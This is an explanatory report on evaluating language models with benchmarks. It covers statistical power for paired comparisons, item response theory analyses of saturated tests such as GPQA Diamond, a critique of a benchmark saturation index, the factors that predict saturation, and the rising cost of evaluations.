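The table gives the number of questions needed, assuming a correlation of 0.5 for the paired columns. Its smallest entries are too low, because the formulas are unreliable when two models differ on only a handful of questions. An evaluator should then calculate the probability directly, treating each of those questions as equally likely to favour either model. If the models differ on five questions and all five favour A, the probability of a result this one-sided in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is not significant at the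 5% level. With six questions, it is 3.1%, which is significant.

For GPQA Diamond, this means that when each model answers each question once, a gap smaller than six questions, or 3.0 points, cannot be significant, however similar the models are. A model that scores 95.45% gets nine questions wrong. To show a significant improvement, its successor would have to correct at least six of those nine with no new mistakes, or at least eight with one new mistake.

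Asking every question several times removes this limit, because each model then has a success rate on each question instead of a single right or wrong mark. It also reduces the noise in the answers. Wang found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages over many attempts, 2 to 4 points are enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from Miller in which more answers per question lower the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

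Repeating the test helps more in a paired comparison than it did for Epoch AI's single scores. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, so a larger share of the remaining noise comes from random variation in the models' answers, which repetition reduces.

Paired comparison requires each model's answer to every question, but many leaderboards publish only totals. It also gives a separate margin of error for each pair of models, which a ranking generally cannot show as one error bar per model. Where the answers are available, software can run the comparison. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that reads the output of common testing tools, and reanalyses a public comparison of several models. After a correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

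### How much information an answer carries

Pairing and repetition reduce the noise in a comparison, but near the ceiling there is also less difference to detect, because most questions have become easy for all the models. Item response theory (IRT), the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, describes this effect for each question.

The Rasch model gives each question only a difficulty. The two-parameter model adds the question's discrimination, a. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly with probability

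p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − z)).

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The plot of p against ability is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at this point and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Increasing a makes the middle of the curve steeper.

An answer is informative if the chance of success changes quickly with ability and the result is not too noisy. The slope of the curve is a·p(1 − p), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p). The item information (or Fisher information) is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

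I = [a·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²p(1 − p).

A test's total information is the sum of the information from its questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of that total.

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model's probability p of answering correctly is 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 95% it is 0.0475, or 19% of the maximum, and at 99% it is 0.0099, or 4%. An evaluator would need about 25 questions that a model answers correctly 99% of the time to learn as much about its ability as from one equally discriminating question that it answers correctly half the time.

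Near 100% accuracy, a benchmark separates models less well even though the standard error of the score shrinks, because the effect of ability on the score shrinks faster. If all questions are alike, the standard error at 99% accuracy is about a fifth of its value at 50%, but a small improvement in ability raises the score only about 1/25 as much.

Multiple choice loses further information because a model can guess the right answer to a question it cannot solve. The next table shows how much information remains if a model guesses at random whenever it cannot solve a question. Each figure is a percentage of the most information that the same question could give without guessing.

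| Chance of solving the question | No guessing | Ten options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 82% | 60% |
| 80% | 64% | 56% | 45% |
| 95% | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| 99% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

With four options, guessing removes 40% of the information in the first row but only about a quarter in the last two, where models have few unsolved questions left to guess on. Making lucky guesses rarer would therefore do little for a saturated test, so any added options would have to make the questions harder to solve.

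The amount of information in an answer depends on both the question and the model that answers it. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 2 and no chance of a correct guess. Models with abilities of −1 and 1 answer it correctly 12% and 88% of the time, so it separates them very well. The gap in ability is the same between models at 3 and 5, but both answer correctly more than 99.7% of the time, and their success rates differ by about a quarter of a percentage point.

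Even a perfectly written question can be useless for comparing strong models, though it may still separate weaker ones. For example, "What makes up most of Earth's core?" is clear and has one right answer, iron. A small model may miss it, but leading models will almost certainly all get it right. Rewording the question or rechecking its answer key would not change that.

GPQA Diamond shows the same pattern across a whole test. On Vals AI's list, GPT-3.5 scores 31%, a 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 54% and GPT-5 scores 86%. The test's 198 questions clearly separate these three models but cannot rank the newest ones.

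### What IRT analyses of benchmarks have found

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used IRT to compare 11 benchmarks with a total of 41,871 questions, among them MMLU, HellaSwag and GPQA Diamond. The study used answers from 12 models, eight strong and four weaker. Its version of IRT gives each question two more parameters, a guessing rate and a "feasibility", which is the chance of success that even a very able model cannot exceed. A neural network estimates all the values from the answers.

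The hardest questions were too easy for the best models. The questions' difficulty was rarely above 1.0, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and other top models had abilities well above 3.0 on the same scale. At a discrimination of 2, the two-parameter formula gives a model with an ability of 3 a 98% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much room a question leaves for future models to improve. They used local efficiency headroom, which they took from a 2021 paper by Vania and colleagues, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*. It is the slope of the question's curve at the ability of the best model tested. If the slope is close to zero, an even better model will hardly do better on the question. Of the 11 benchmarks, GPQA Diamond had the most headroom on average, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had the least. DeepSeek-V3,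 one of the strongest models in this comparison, came out in December 2024. GPQA Diamond was saturated by September 2026.

The results also show that high discrimination alone does not make a benchmark informative. MATH, a set of competition problems, ranked first for average discrimination but only tenth for average information, while GPQA Diamond ranked last for discrimination and first for information. A steep curve does little to separate models that are all on its flat upper part.

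Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a better choice of questions could separate the strong models again. They compared rankings from different sets of questions with a reference ranking from two websites where people vote for the better of two answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For the strong models alone, τ was 0.24 with all the questions and 0.90 with the 1,000 most informative ones. The values fit a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs. If so, the ranking from all the questions matched the voters' order on 13 pairs, and the ranking from the selected questions matched it on 20.

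A random sample of 1,000 questions separated the strong models no better than the full set did. The strong models scored practically the same on the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination, because these questions mainly separate strong models from weak ones.

The experiment is small, with only twelve right-or-wrong answers for estimating four parameters of each question, so the values for single questions are much less reliable than the averages for whole benchmarks. The researchers also ranked some of the same models whose answers they had used to estimate the information in each question. Popularity with voters is also different from accuracy on exam questions. Still, the researchers did not use the voters' ranking to choose the questions, so the jump from 0.24 to 0.90 is unlikely to be only a product of the selection.

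### Signal and noise during training

Developers have a related problem when choosing training data. They often train small models on several candidate datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that gave the best benchmark score. This works only if the benchmark can separate the small models and their ranking holds at the larger size.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell which benchmarks are suitable. They tested 30 benchmarks on 375 open models with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters. Their measure compares the spread of scores between models with the fluctuation of a single model's score late in training:

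signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few scores / mean of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The model changes little between the last checkpoints, so most of the movement in its score is random. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 1-billion-parameter model's scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

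The researchers tested the ratio on models trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced higher-scoring small models on a benchmark also produced higher-scoring models with 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs for which this held is the benchmark's decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone, but the ratio between them explained 63% of its variation across benchmarks. HellaSwag shows why both are needed. It has low noise, because its scores fluctuate little during training, but also low signal, because different models score close together.

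A larger test did not always have a better signal-to-noise ratio. When the researchers ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by this ratio, the top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full test, and their decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. Flawed questions may be part of the reason. An earlier review had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance alone would put about seven there, so this is only weak evidence that errors make a test worse at separating models.

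Changing how answers are scored had a much larger effect. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for length, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. On the same questions, this raised the ratio from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 11.8 to 14.9 on HellaSwag. When results from models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion, decision accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 74% to 95%. A right-or-wrong mark hides the difference between a model that gives the correct answer slightly more probability than the alternatives and one that gives it nearly all the probability. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

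The ratio does not directly measure how well a benchmark separates finished models at the top of a leaderboard. Its noise term includes fluctuations during training but not the chance variation from which questions are in the test. Its signal term uses the highest and lowest scores, so a single weak model can make a benchmark look better at separating models than it is. Scores on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list span 68 points, but the top five are within 1.5 points of each other, which is about one standard error of a single score.

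## Which benchmarks saturate and what predicts it

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks and looked for properties that the saturated ones share, such as age, size and answer format. They rated nearly half of the benchmarks as highly saturated. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors, although the link with the number of questions comes partly from how they measured saturation.

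### Choosing and describing 60 benchmarks

The team started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 technical reports and model cards (documents that describe a new model) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept those that appeared in at least five reports, had public documentation and clear scoring rules, contained only text, and had a leaderboard with scores for several models. It found two more candidates by searching highly cited papers. It then looked for under-represented kinds of benchmarks, such as multilingual ones, so that it could compare groups. The final 60 include MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, as well as programming and agent tests.

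The results therefore apply to benchmarks that developers actually use. Tests that few developers ever adopted are mostly missing.

Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, and a second person reviewed each entry. The team took the five best scores from public leaderboards. Many leaderboards omit new models, and two leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different test conditions, so the team preferred prominent, recent and verified leaderboards.

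### The saturation index

For each benchmark, the researchers took the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n. They divided the gap between the two scores by a standard error to get R, and converted R into an index between 0 and 1:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²).

If the top five models all have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. An index of 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything less as very low.

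This formula uses √n where the ordinary standard error uses n, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had only 100. The change is meant to keep test size from dominating the result, but it also means a large test can get a high index even when its top models clearly differ.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 94%. With 198 questions, as in GPQA Diamond, the saturation index is 0.99. With 12,000 questions, about the size of MMLU-Pro, it is 0.90, on the border between high and very high saturation. But at that size the one-point gap is 3.4 ordinary standard errors, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. If the formula used n, the number of questions, the index would be 0.83 for the small test and practically zero for the large one.

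Some of Akhtar and colleagues' examples have the same problem. The table also shows the gap in ordinary standard errors, which is R multiplied by the fourth root of n.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.6 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 1.4 | 0.92 | Very high |
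| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.9 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 4.2 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 8.7 | 0.22 | Low |

LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated even though an ordinary significance test would separate its first and fifth models. The index is "high" whenever R is below about 0.6, which allows a gap between the first and fifth models of 2.2 ordinary standard errors on a benchmark with 198 questions, and of more than 6 on one with 12,000.

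Akhtar and colleagues' formula uses the square root of n by default but allows any exponent from 0 to 1. Replacing √n with n moves each of the five examples to another band (MATH-500 drops from very high to low) but does not change their order.

Using √n instead of n can change how tests rank on the index when they differ greatly in size. Suppose one test has 198 questions and top two scores of 95% and 91%, while another has 12,000 questions and top two scores of 95% and 94%. The smaller test has the lower index with √n (0.84 against 0.90) but the higher index with n (0.09 against practically zero).

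Some correction seems reasonable, because more questions reduce the noise from the choice of questions but not the noise from differences in prompts and marking rules, which can move a score by a point or more. A small lead on a very large test may therefore disappear when another evaluator runs it. Measuring this extra noise and adding it to the standard error would be more convincing than using the square root, which assumes a certain amount of it.

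LiveBench is an example of stagnation because its index is high even though its best model scores only about 79%. For GPQA Diamond, Akhtar and colleagues recorded top scores from 82.9% (GLM 4.6) to 87.7% (Grok 4), which gives an index of 0.88. Their entry lists 564 questions instead of 198, but using 564 would lower the index only to 0.80, which is in the same band. The best models have since passed 95%.

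### How common saturation is

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 that were very high. These bands depend heavily on the exponent, so the total of 29 is much less certain than the finding that many benchmarks have closely clustered top scores.

Other definitions give different totals. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026), a summary of a study of 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, treats a benchmark as saturated once a model scores at least 80%, which had happened on 27 of the 52. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, requires the gap between the best and the median model to be less than 5% of the possible score range. Only four met this condition, including BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and IMDB (film reviews).

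The first two studies report similar shares, 48% and 52%, but measure different things. The 80% rule would exclude LiveBench, where the top models are tied at 79%, but include a test on which they score 82%, 88% and 94%. The median rule is stricter because it requires a typical model to have nearly caught up with the best one. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, reject any universal score threshold because saturation depends on which models evaluators compare and how they run the test.

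### Age and test size

Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The mean index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest, but the trend is not statistically significant. If each age group had about 20 benchmarks, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups would amount to two or three highly saturated benchmarks, and it would have to be about 30 percentage points to be significant.

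Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimizing their models for the same fixed tests, which gradually narrows the gaps between the models' scores. Their data are consistent with this but cannot prove it, because older benchmarks may have been easier from the start.

Age matters much more under the 80% rule. Of the 25 benchmarks in the Ouroboros study on which no model had reached 80%, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Much of the difference comes from how each measure defines saturation. Models have had more time to pass 80% on an old test, whereas a new and very hard test can have a high saturation index if all the leading models do equally badly on it.

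Larger tests had lower saturation indices. This makes sense because more questions allow evaluators to detect smaller gaps between models, but the formula also guarantees part of the result. With top scores of 95% and 90%, the index is 0.77 for 198 questions and 0.14 for 12,000, even though the gap between the scores is the same. It would be fairer to check whether the gaps are wider on larger tests.

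The researchers also fitted a regression that predicts the index from all the recorded properties together. It explained 88% of the variation across the 60 benchmarks used to fit it, but this figure does not show how accurately it would predict saturation on new ones. Benchmark age and test size had the most consistent effects.

### Other expected predictors

The study tested several common beliefs about which benchmarks last longer.

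| Expectation | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No detectable difference |
| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended answers | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Templated questions saturate faster than freely written ones | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
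| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More saturation in English-only tests, but they are older (48.9 months on average against 32.9) |
| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic sets | Less saturation in expert-written sets than in others of similar age; synthetic sets are too new to judge |
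| Widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | No significant link with citations after accounting for age (p = 0.12) |

Keeping a test private should help if models memorize public questions, and Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. They found no benefit from private tests and warn benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone, but their study provides little evidence about whether secrecy works because only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, that could have been luck, because four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be free of high saturation about 6% of the time.

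The comparison of answer formats is stronger because the two groups are larger and similar in age. It does not support the idea that replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers would by itself keep a benchmark useful for longer. But each group has about 30 benchmarks, so their saturation rates could differ by up to 25 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

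Expert authorship is the only design choice in the table that seems to help. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, which were also older, but the difference held at similar ages. Some expert-written benchmarks, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. This may be because experts write harder questions, in which case the advantage lasts only until models can answer them. By August 2026, the best reported score on the second version of ARC-AGI was 92.5%, according to Agarwal and Jain's *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

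### Benchmarks with known quality problems

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, and those 40 were more saturated than the other 20. The problems included wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, contamination, unbalanced content and unstable test set-ups. This difference could mean that flawed questions cause saturation.

But the benchmarks with documented problems were much older, at an average of 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others. Age could explain some of the difference, since researchers have had longer to find mistakes in an old test and developers have had longer to improve their scores on it. Methods of writing benchmarks may also have improved. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that their data cannot separate these explanations from a direct effect, such as flaws that let models score higher.

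Saturation can also lead to the discovery of flaws. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks in which AI agents rerun the code of published research. They read the agents' logs after the best agents had come close to a perfect score, and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. If people inspect saturated benchmarks more closely, those benchmarks will have more documented flaws even if their questions were no worse to begin with.

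The broad category of "quality issues" also combines problems with different effects. Contamination can raise scores, while a wrong answer key lowers the score of a model that knows the answer. A count of benchmarks with such issues cannot show how either problem affects the gaps between models.

### Using the index to look for permanent limits

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the index to support a theory that some tasks have a limit on reliability that no model can exceed. This reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. The ceiling is 100% for a complete arithmetic problem, which determines its answer, but lower for a request for a good short story, which leaves much to the reader's taste.

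Majumdar combined Akhtar and colleagues' data on code, mathematics and question answering with seven writing benchmarks. All the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of them were highly saturated. Two question-answering sets, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had closely clustered top models without near-perfect scores. Majumdar takes the writing results as a sign that part of the task cannot be resolved.

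The pattern fits the theory, but the index is weak evidence for a permanent limit. The index was already high for GPQA Diamond before scores rose several more points. Models may also cluster on writing tests because developers use similar methods, or because the judges cannot distinguish good stories from very good ones.

The formula also suits writing scores badly because it assumes right-or-wrong marks. Marks on a continuous scale with the same average vary less, so the formula tends to overstate the noise and raise the index. Akhtar and colleagues note that scores from judges need a different estimate of uncertainty.

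### When evaluators retire a benchmark

Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models but keeps the old results online as an archive. Developers retire tests less formally, by leaving them out of their reports. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain looked at the published results of four leading models: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They found no scores for MMLU, MATH-500 or the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Saturation is a likely reason, but the researchers caution that a developer may also omit a test because of its cost or to make a model look better.

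Retiring a benchmark makes it harder to compare the leading models with others. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scores 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, but none of the four leading models has a published score on either. Developers still report results on GPQA Diamond, where Sarvam-105B scores 78.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.1%.

Whether a saturated benchmark needs replacing depends on why its scores have converged. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. Similar scores can hide real differences between models if the test is too small or too narrow, but if the best models have mastered the task, a harder test would measure something else. In slides from June 2026, they describe saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems as the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that models have the skill it is meant to test. They consider fixed lists of benchmarks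 in AI regulation especially vulnerable, since regulators often cannot update them as fast as the tests saturate.

Fresh questions can help distinguish mastery from adaptation to a particular test. Nadgir and colleagues gave agents 19 new tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench Hard does not cover, such as physics and engineering. Two of the 12 agent set-ups solved all of them, and the top five were statistically indistinguishable. These results suggest that the high scores on the original test reflected a broader skill. With so few tasks, however, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

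Nadgir and colleagues argue against automatically retiring a benchmark and building a harder one, because a test can measure more than accuracy. They ran five agents repeatedly on a corrected version of CORE-Bench. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their stated confidence averaged only 32% and did not help predict which runs had failed.

The text of correct answers may also help predict how well models will do on harder questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this on science, mathematics, programming and security benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. The researchers selected questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. A judge model compared newer models' correct solutions with those of earlier models, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict the newer models'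 performance on harder questions. The average squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average earlier one.

That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving quickly, and in mathematics and science the method failed to beat it in four of the ten half-year periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and solved problems in a new way. A judge may therefore be least reliable when a new kind of model arrives.

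Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors decide in advance when they will revise, extend or retire a test. They also want leaderboards to publish confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores. They plan an index that tracks saturation continuously, but it would need up-to-date leaderboards, and a leaderboard stops providing current data once evaluators retire its test.

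## What an evaluation costs and what drives the bill

The cost of an evaluation is the product of five factors:

cost = questions × repeated runs × models × tokens per answer × price per token.

When a developer tests a model during training, every checkpoint counts as another model. The last two factors stand for a sum, because companies charge one price for input tokens (the text a model reads) and a higher one for output tokens (the text it writes, including its reasoning). OpenAI also charges a third, lower price for cached input, which is text its servers recently processed for an earlier request.

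### The same test with short and long answers

In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Anthropic's top model at the same prices as Astra.

Suppose a test has 12,000 questions, about as many as MMLU-Pro, and each question is 300 tokens long. Astra's input is then 3.6 million tokens, which cost $28.80. If the model answers each question with a letter and a few other characters, about 5 tokens, the output adds $2.40. If it reasons for 8,000 tokens before each answer, the output is 96 million tokens and adds $3,840.

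| Test, answered once | Sol, short reply | Sol, long reasoning | Astra, short reply | Astra, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | $0.13 | $16 | $0.51 | $64 |
| A test with 12,000 questions | $7.80 | $967 | $31.20 | $3,869 |

Reasoning makes the run 124 times as expensive and changes where an evaluator can save money. With short replies, input accounts for 92% of the bill, so prompt length matters. Adding five solved examples, totaling 1,500 tokens, before every question would add $144 to Astra's bill at the normal price but only about $7 at the cached price. With long reasoning, input is less than 1% of the bill, so caching hardly helps. An evaluator can save more by waiting for the answers, since OpenAI takes 40% off Astra's price for background requests, which can take up to eight hours.

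Measured costs vary even more. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, publishes the average cost per question in its *GPQA Diamond* table (2026). On 20 November, the most accurate model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote 8,440 tokens and cost 9.5 cents per question, or $19 for all 198 questions. The cost of a full run in the table ranges from about one cent, for a model that scores barely better than guessing (27.7%), to $166.

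Answer length explains much of this variation. In OpenRouter's October table, GPT-5 wrote 20,900 tokens per question and cost 21 cents, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 1,980 tokens and cost 2.1 cents. The cost per token was about the same, so the newer model was ten times cheaper because it wrote less. It also scored nearly nine points higher. Reasoning effort and question difficulty can matter as much as the choice of model. Bayram paid about a tenth of a cent per question to run GPT-6 Astra with low effort on Turkish exam questions, while OpenRouter reports 11 cents for the same model on GPQA Diamond.

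Thousands of requests cost very little when the models are small and the answers are short. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of decision-making by language models, reports a cost of $5.35 for 16,564 requests to eight models. The follow-up experiments cost about $45, partly because some models often did not follow the required answer format and the researchers had to repeat those requests. The formula does not include such retries.

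### From HELM to agents

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers released in 2022, was an early sign that testing could be expensive. It covered 30 models and 42 test scenarios, some of them multiple-choice. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, fees for commercial models ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. Open models, which the researchers could run themselves, took 540 to 4,200 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). The total was roughly $100,000.

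*MedHELM* (2025), a medical successor to HELM with 35 benchmarks, estimates evaluation costs of $805 for GPT-4o mini, $1,806 for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and $11,739 for all nine models together. These are upper limits because they assume every answer reaches the maximum length. They also include the cost of a jury of language models that marks answers, which a multiple-choice test does not need.

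Reasoning models made testing more expensive soon after they appeared. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* (2025), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others. That is about $430 for each reasoning model and at most $30 for each of the rest.

Developers' evaluation costs multiply for a different reason. They test the same model many times while training it. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models so that others could study how models change during training. Running a 12,000-question test on all 2,464 checkpoints would produce 29.6 million answers. Perlitz and colleagues warned in a 2023 paper, which the coalition cites, that testing checkpoints can cost more than training the model. This is most likely for small models with short training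 runs, because the benchmark stays the same length however little the training cost.

Multiple-choice questions are cheap compared with tasks for AI agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 each. That is about 19 times what Gemini 4 Argon costs per question on GPQA Diamond. An agent works in many steps, such as opening a web page or running a program, and the model usually rereads the record of earlier steps at each new one. A multiple-choice question normally takes one short prompt and one reply.

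Agent tests also need more repetition. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, success can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% if the agent has to succeed on all eight attempts. The EvalEval Coalition estimates that running every test on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Eight runs of GPQA Diamond with Gemini 4 Argon would cost $150.

### The falling price of a given score

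Reaching the same benchmark score costs evaluators much less each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching given scores fell 13-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's tracking of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the same trend as a drop of about 47% per quarter since 2023.

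In one of their examples, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, which Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes as a 725-fold decline. The cost of the full test fell from $59 to 8 cents. This was unusually fast, since at the average rate of 13-fold a year the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

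Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. It also cites another group's finding that the cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on MATH-500 but only about threefold on AIME 2024, a set of harder competition problems.

That group's measure, the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success, doesn't suit multiple-choice tests because a cheap model can do well on it by guessing. By this measure, the cheapest model in OpenRouter's November table costs about 0.02 cents per correct answer on GPQA Diamond, and Gemini 4 Argon costs 9.8 cents. Epoch AI avoids the problem by setting a score that a model has to reach.

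### The cost of testing the newest models

Testing what this year's models can do may not get cheaper even as the price of last year's performance falls. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, Cottier (2025) pointed out that reasoning models often do better the more an evaluator spends on running them. He estimated that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. The abilities such testing would reveal soon become cheap enough for many people to use, so without it society has less time to prepare.

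In a 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, distinguishes the spending needed for a fixed score from the score that a fixed budget buys. The spending needed for a fixed score can fall quickly while the best attainable score still requires more spending than before. METR also describes a comparison in which the UK's AI Security Institute limited agents to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, they succeeded too often for it to estimate how long a task they could handle. A spending limit can therefore keep a test useful for longer, but the scores no longer show what the models can do at their best.

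The newest models have not become more expensive to test on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 4 Argon scores 96.5% and costs less than a third as much to test as o3, which scored 75%. Extra effort also improves scores little on a test this close to its ceiling. In October, the Pro version of GPT-6 Astra cost 33 cents per question, three times as much as the ordinary version, and scored 1.1 points higher. That difference is about two questions, too few to show that the Pro version is better. Cottier's concern applies more to difficult agent tasks, where longer work can still turn failures into successes.

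Saturation also makes comparisons more expensive. A paired comparison needs about 14,900 questions to reliably detect a half-point gap between models scoring near 95%. At Gemini 4 Argon's 9.5 cents per question, that would cost about $1,400 per model, compared with $19 for GPQA Diamond. A large company could easily pay this, but writing 14,900 sound questions of the right difficulty would be much harder.

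### Who is priced out

The EvalEval Coalition argues that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits when testing leading agents. A single run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829, which the coalition says can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget. PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run. Comparing six models on it with three runs each would cost more than $150,000.

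Outside testers are short of time and access as well as money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who have days instead of weeks before a model's release and share a single connection with a usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes the short deadlines, limited access and expensive benchmarks to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

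Usage limits can make even a cheap multiple-choice test impractical. On OpenRouter, Gemini 4 Argon takes 1.7 minutes per question. A tester limited to one question at a time would finish GPQA Diamond in under six hours, but a test with 12,000 questions would take about two weeks.

New questions can also be expensive to obtain. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark in which models find and exploit unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Few multiple-choice questions cost nearly that much, but his example shows that obtaining questions may cost more than running the test.

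Much of the spending pays for results that somebody else already has. A developer, a university and an auditor may each run the same model on the same benchmark because earlier teams published only a total score. To reduce this duplication, the coalition has created Every Eval Ever, a common format for sharing results. Sharing models' answers to individual questions would also let evaluators make paired comparisons without rerunning older models.

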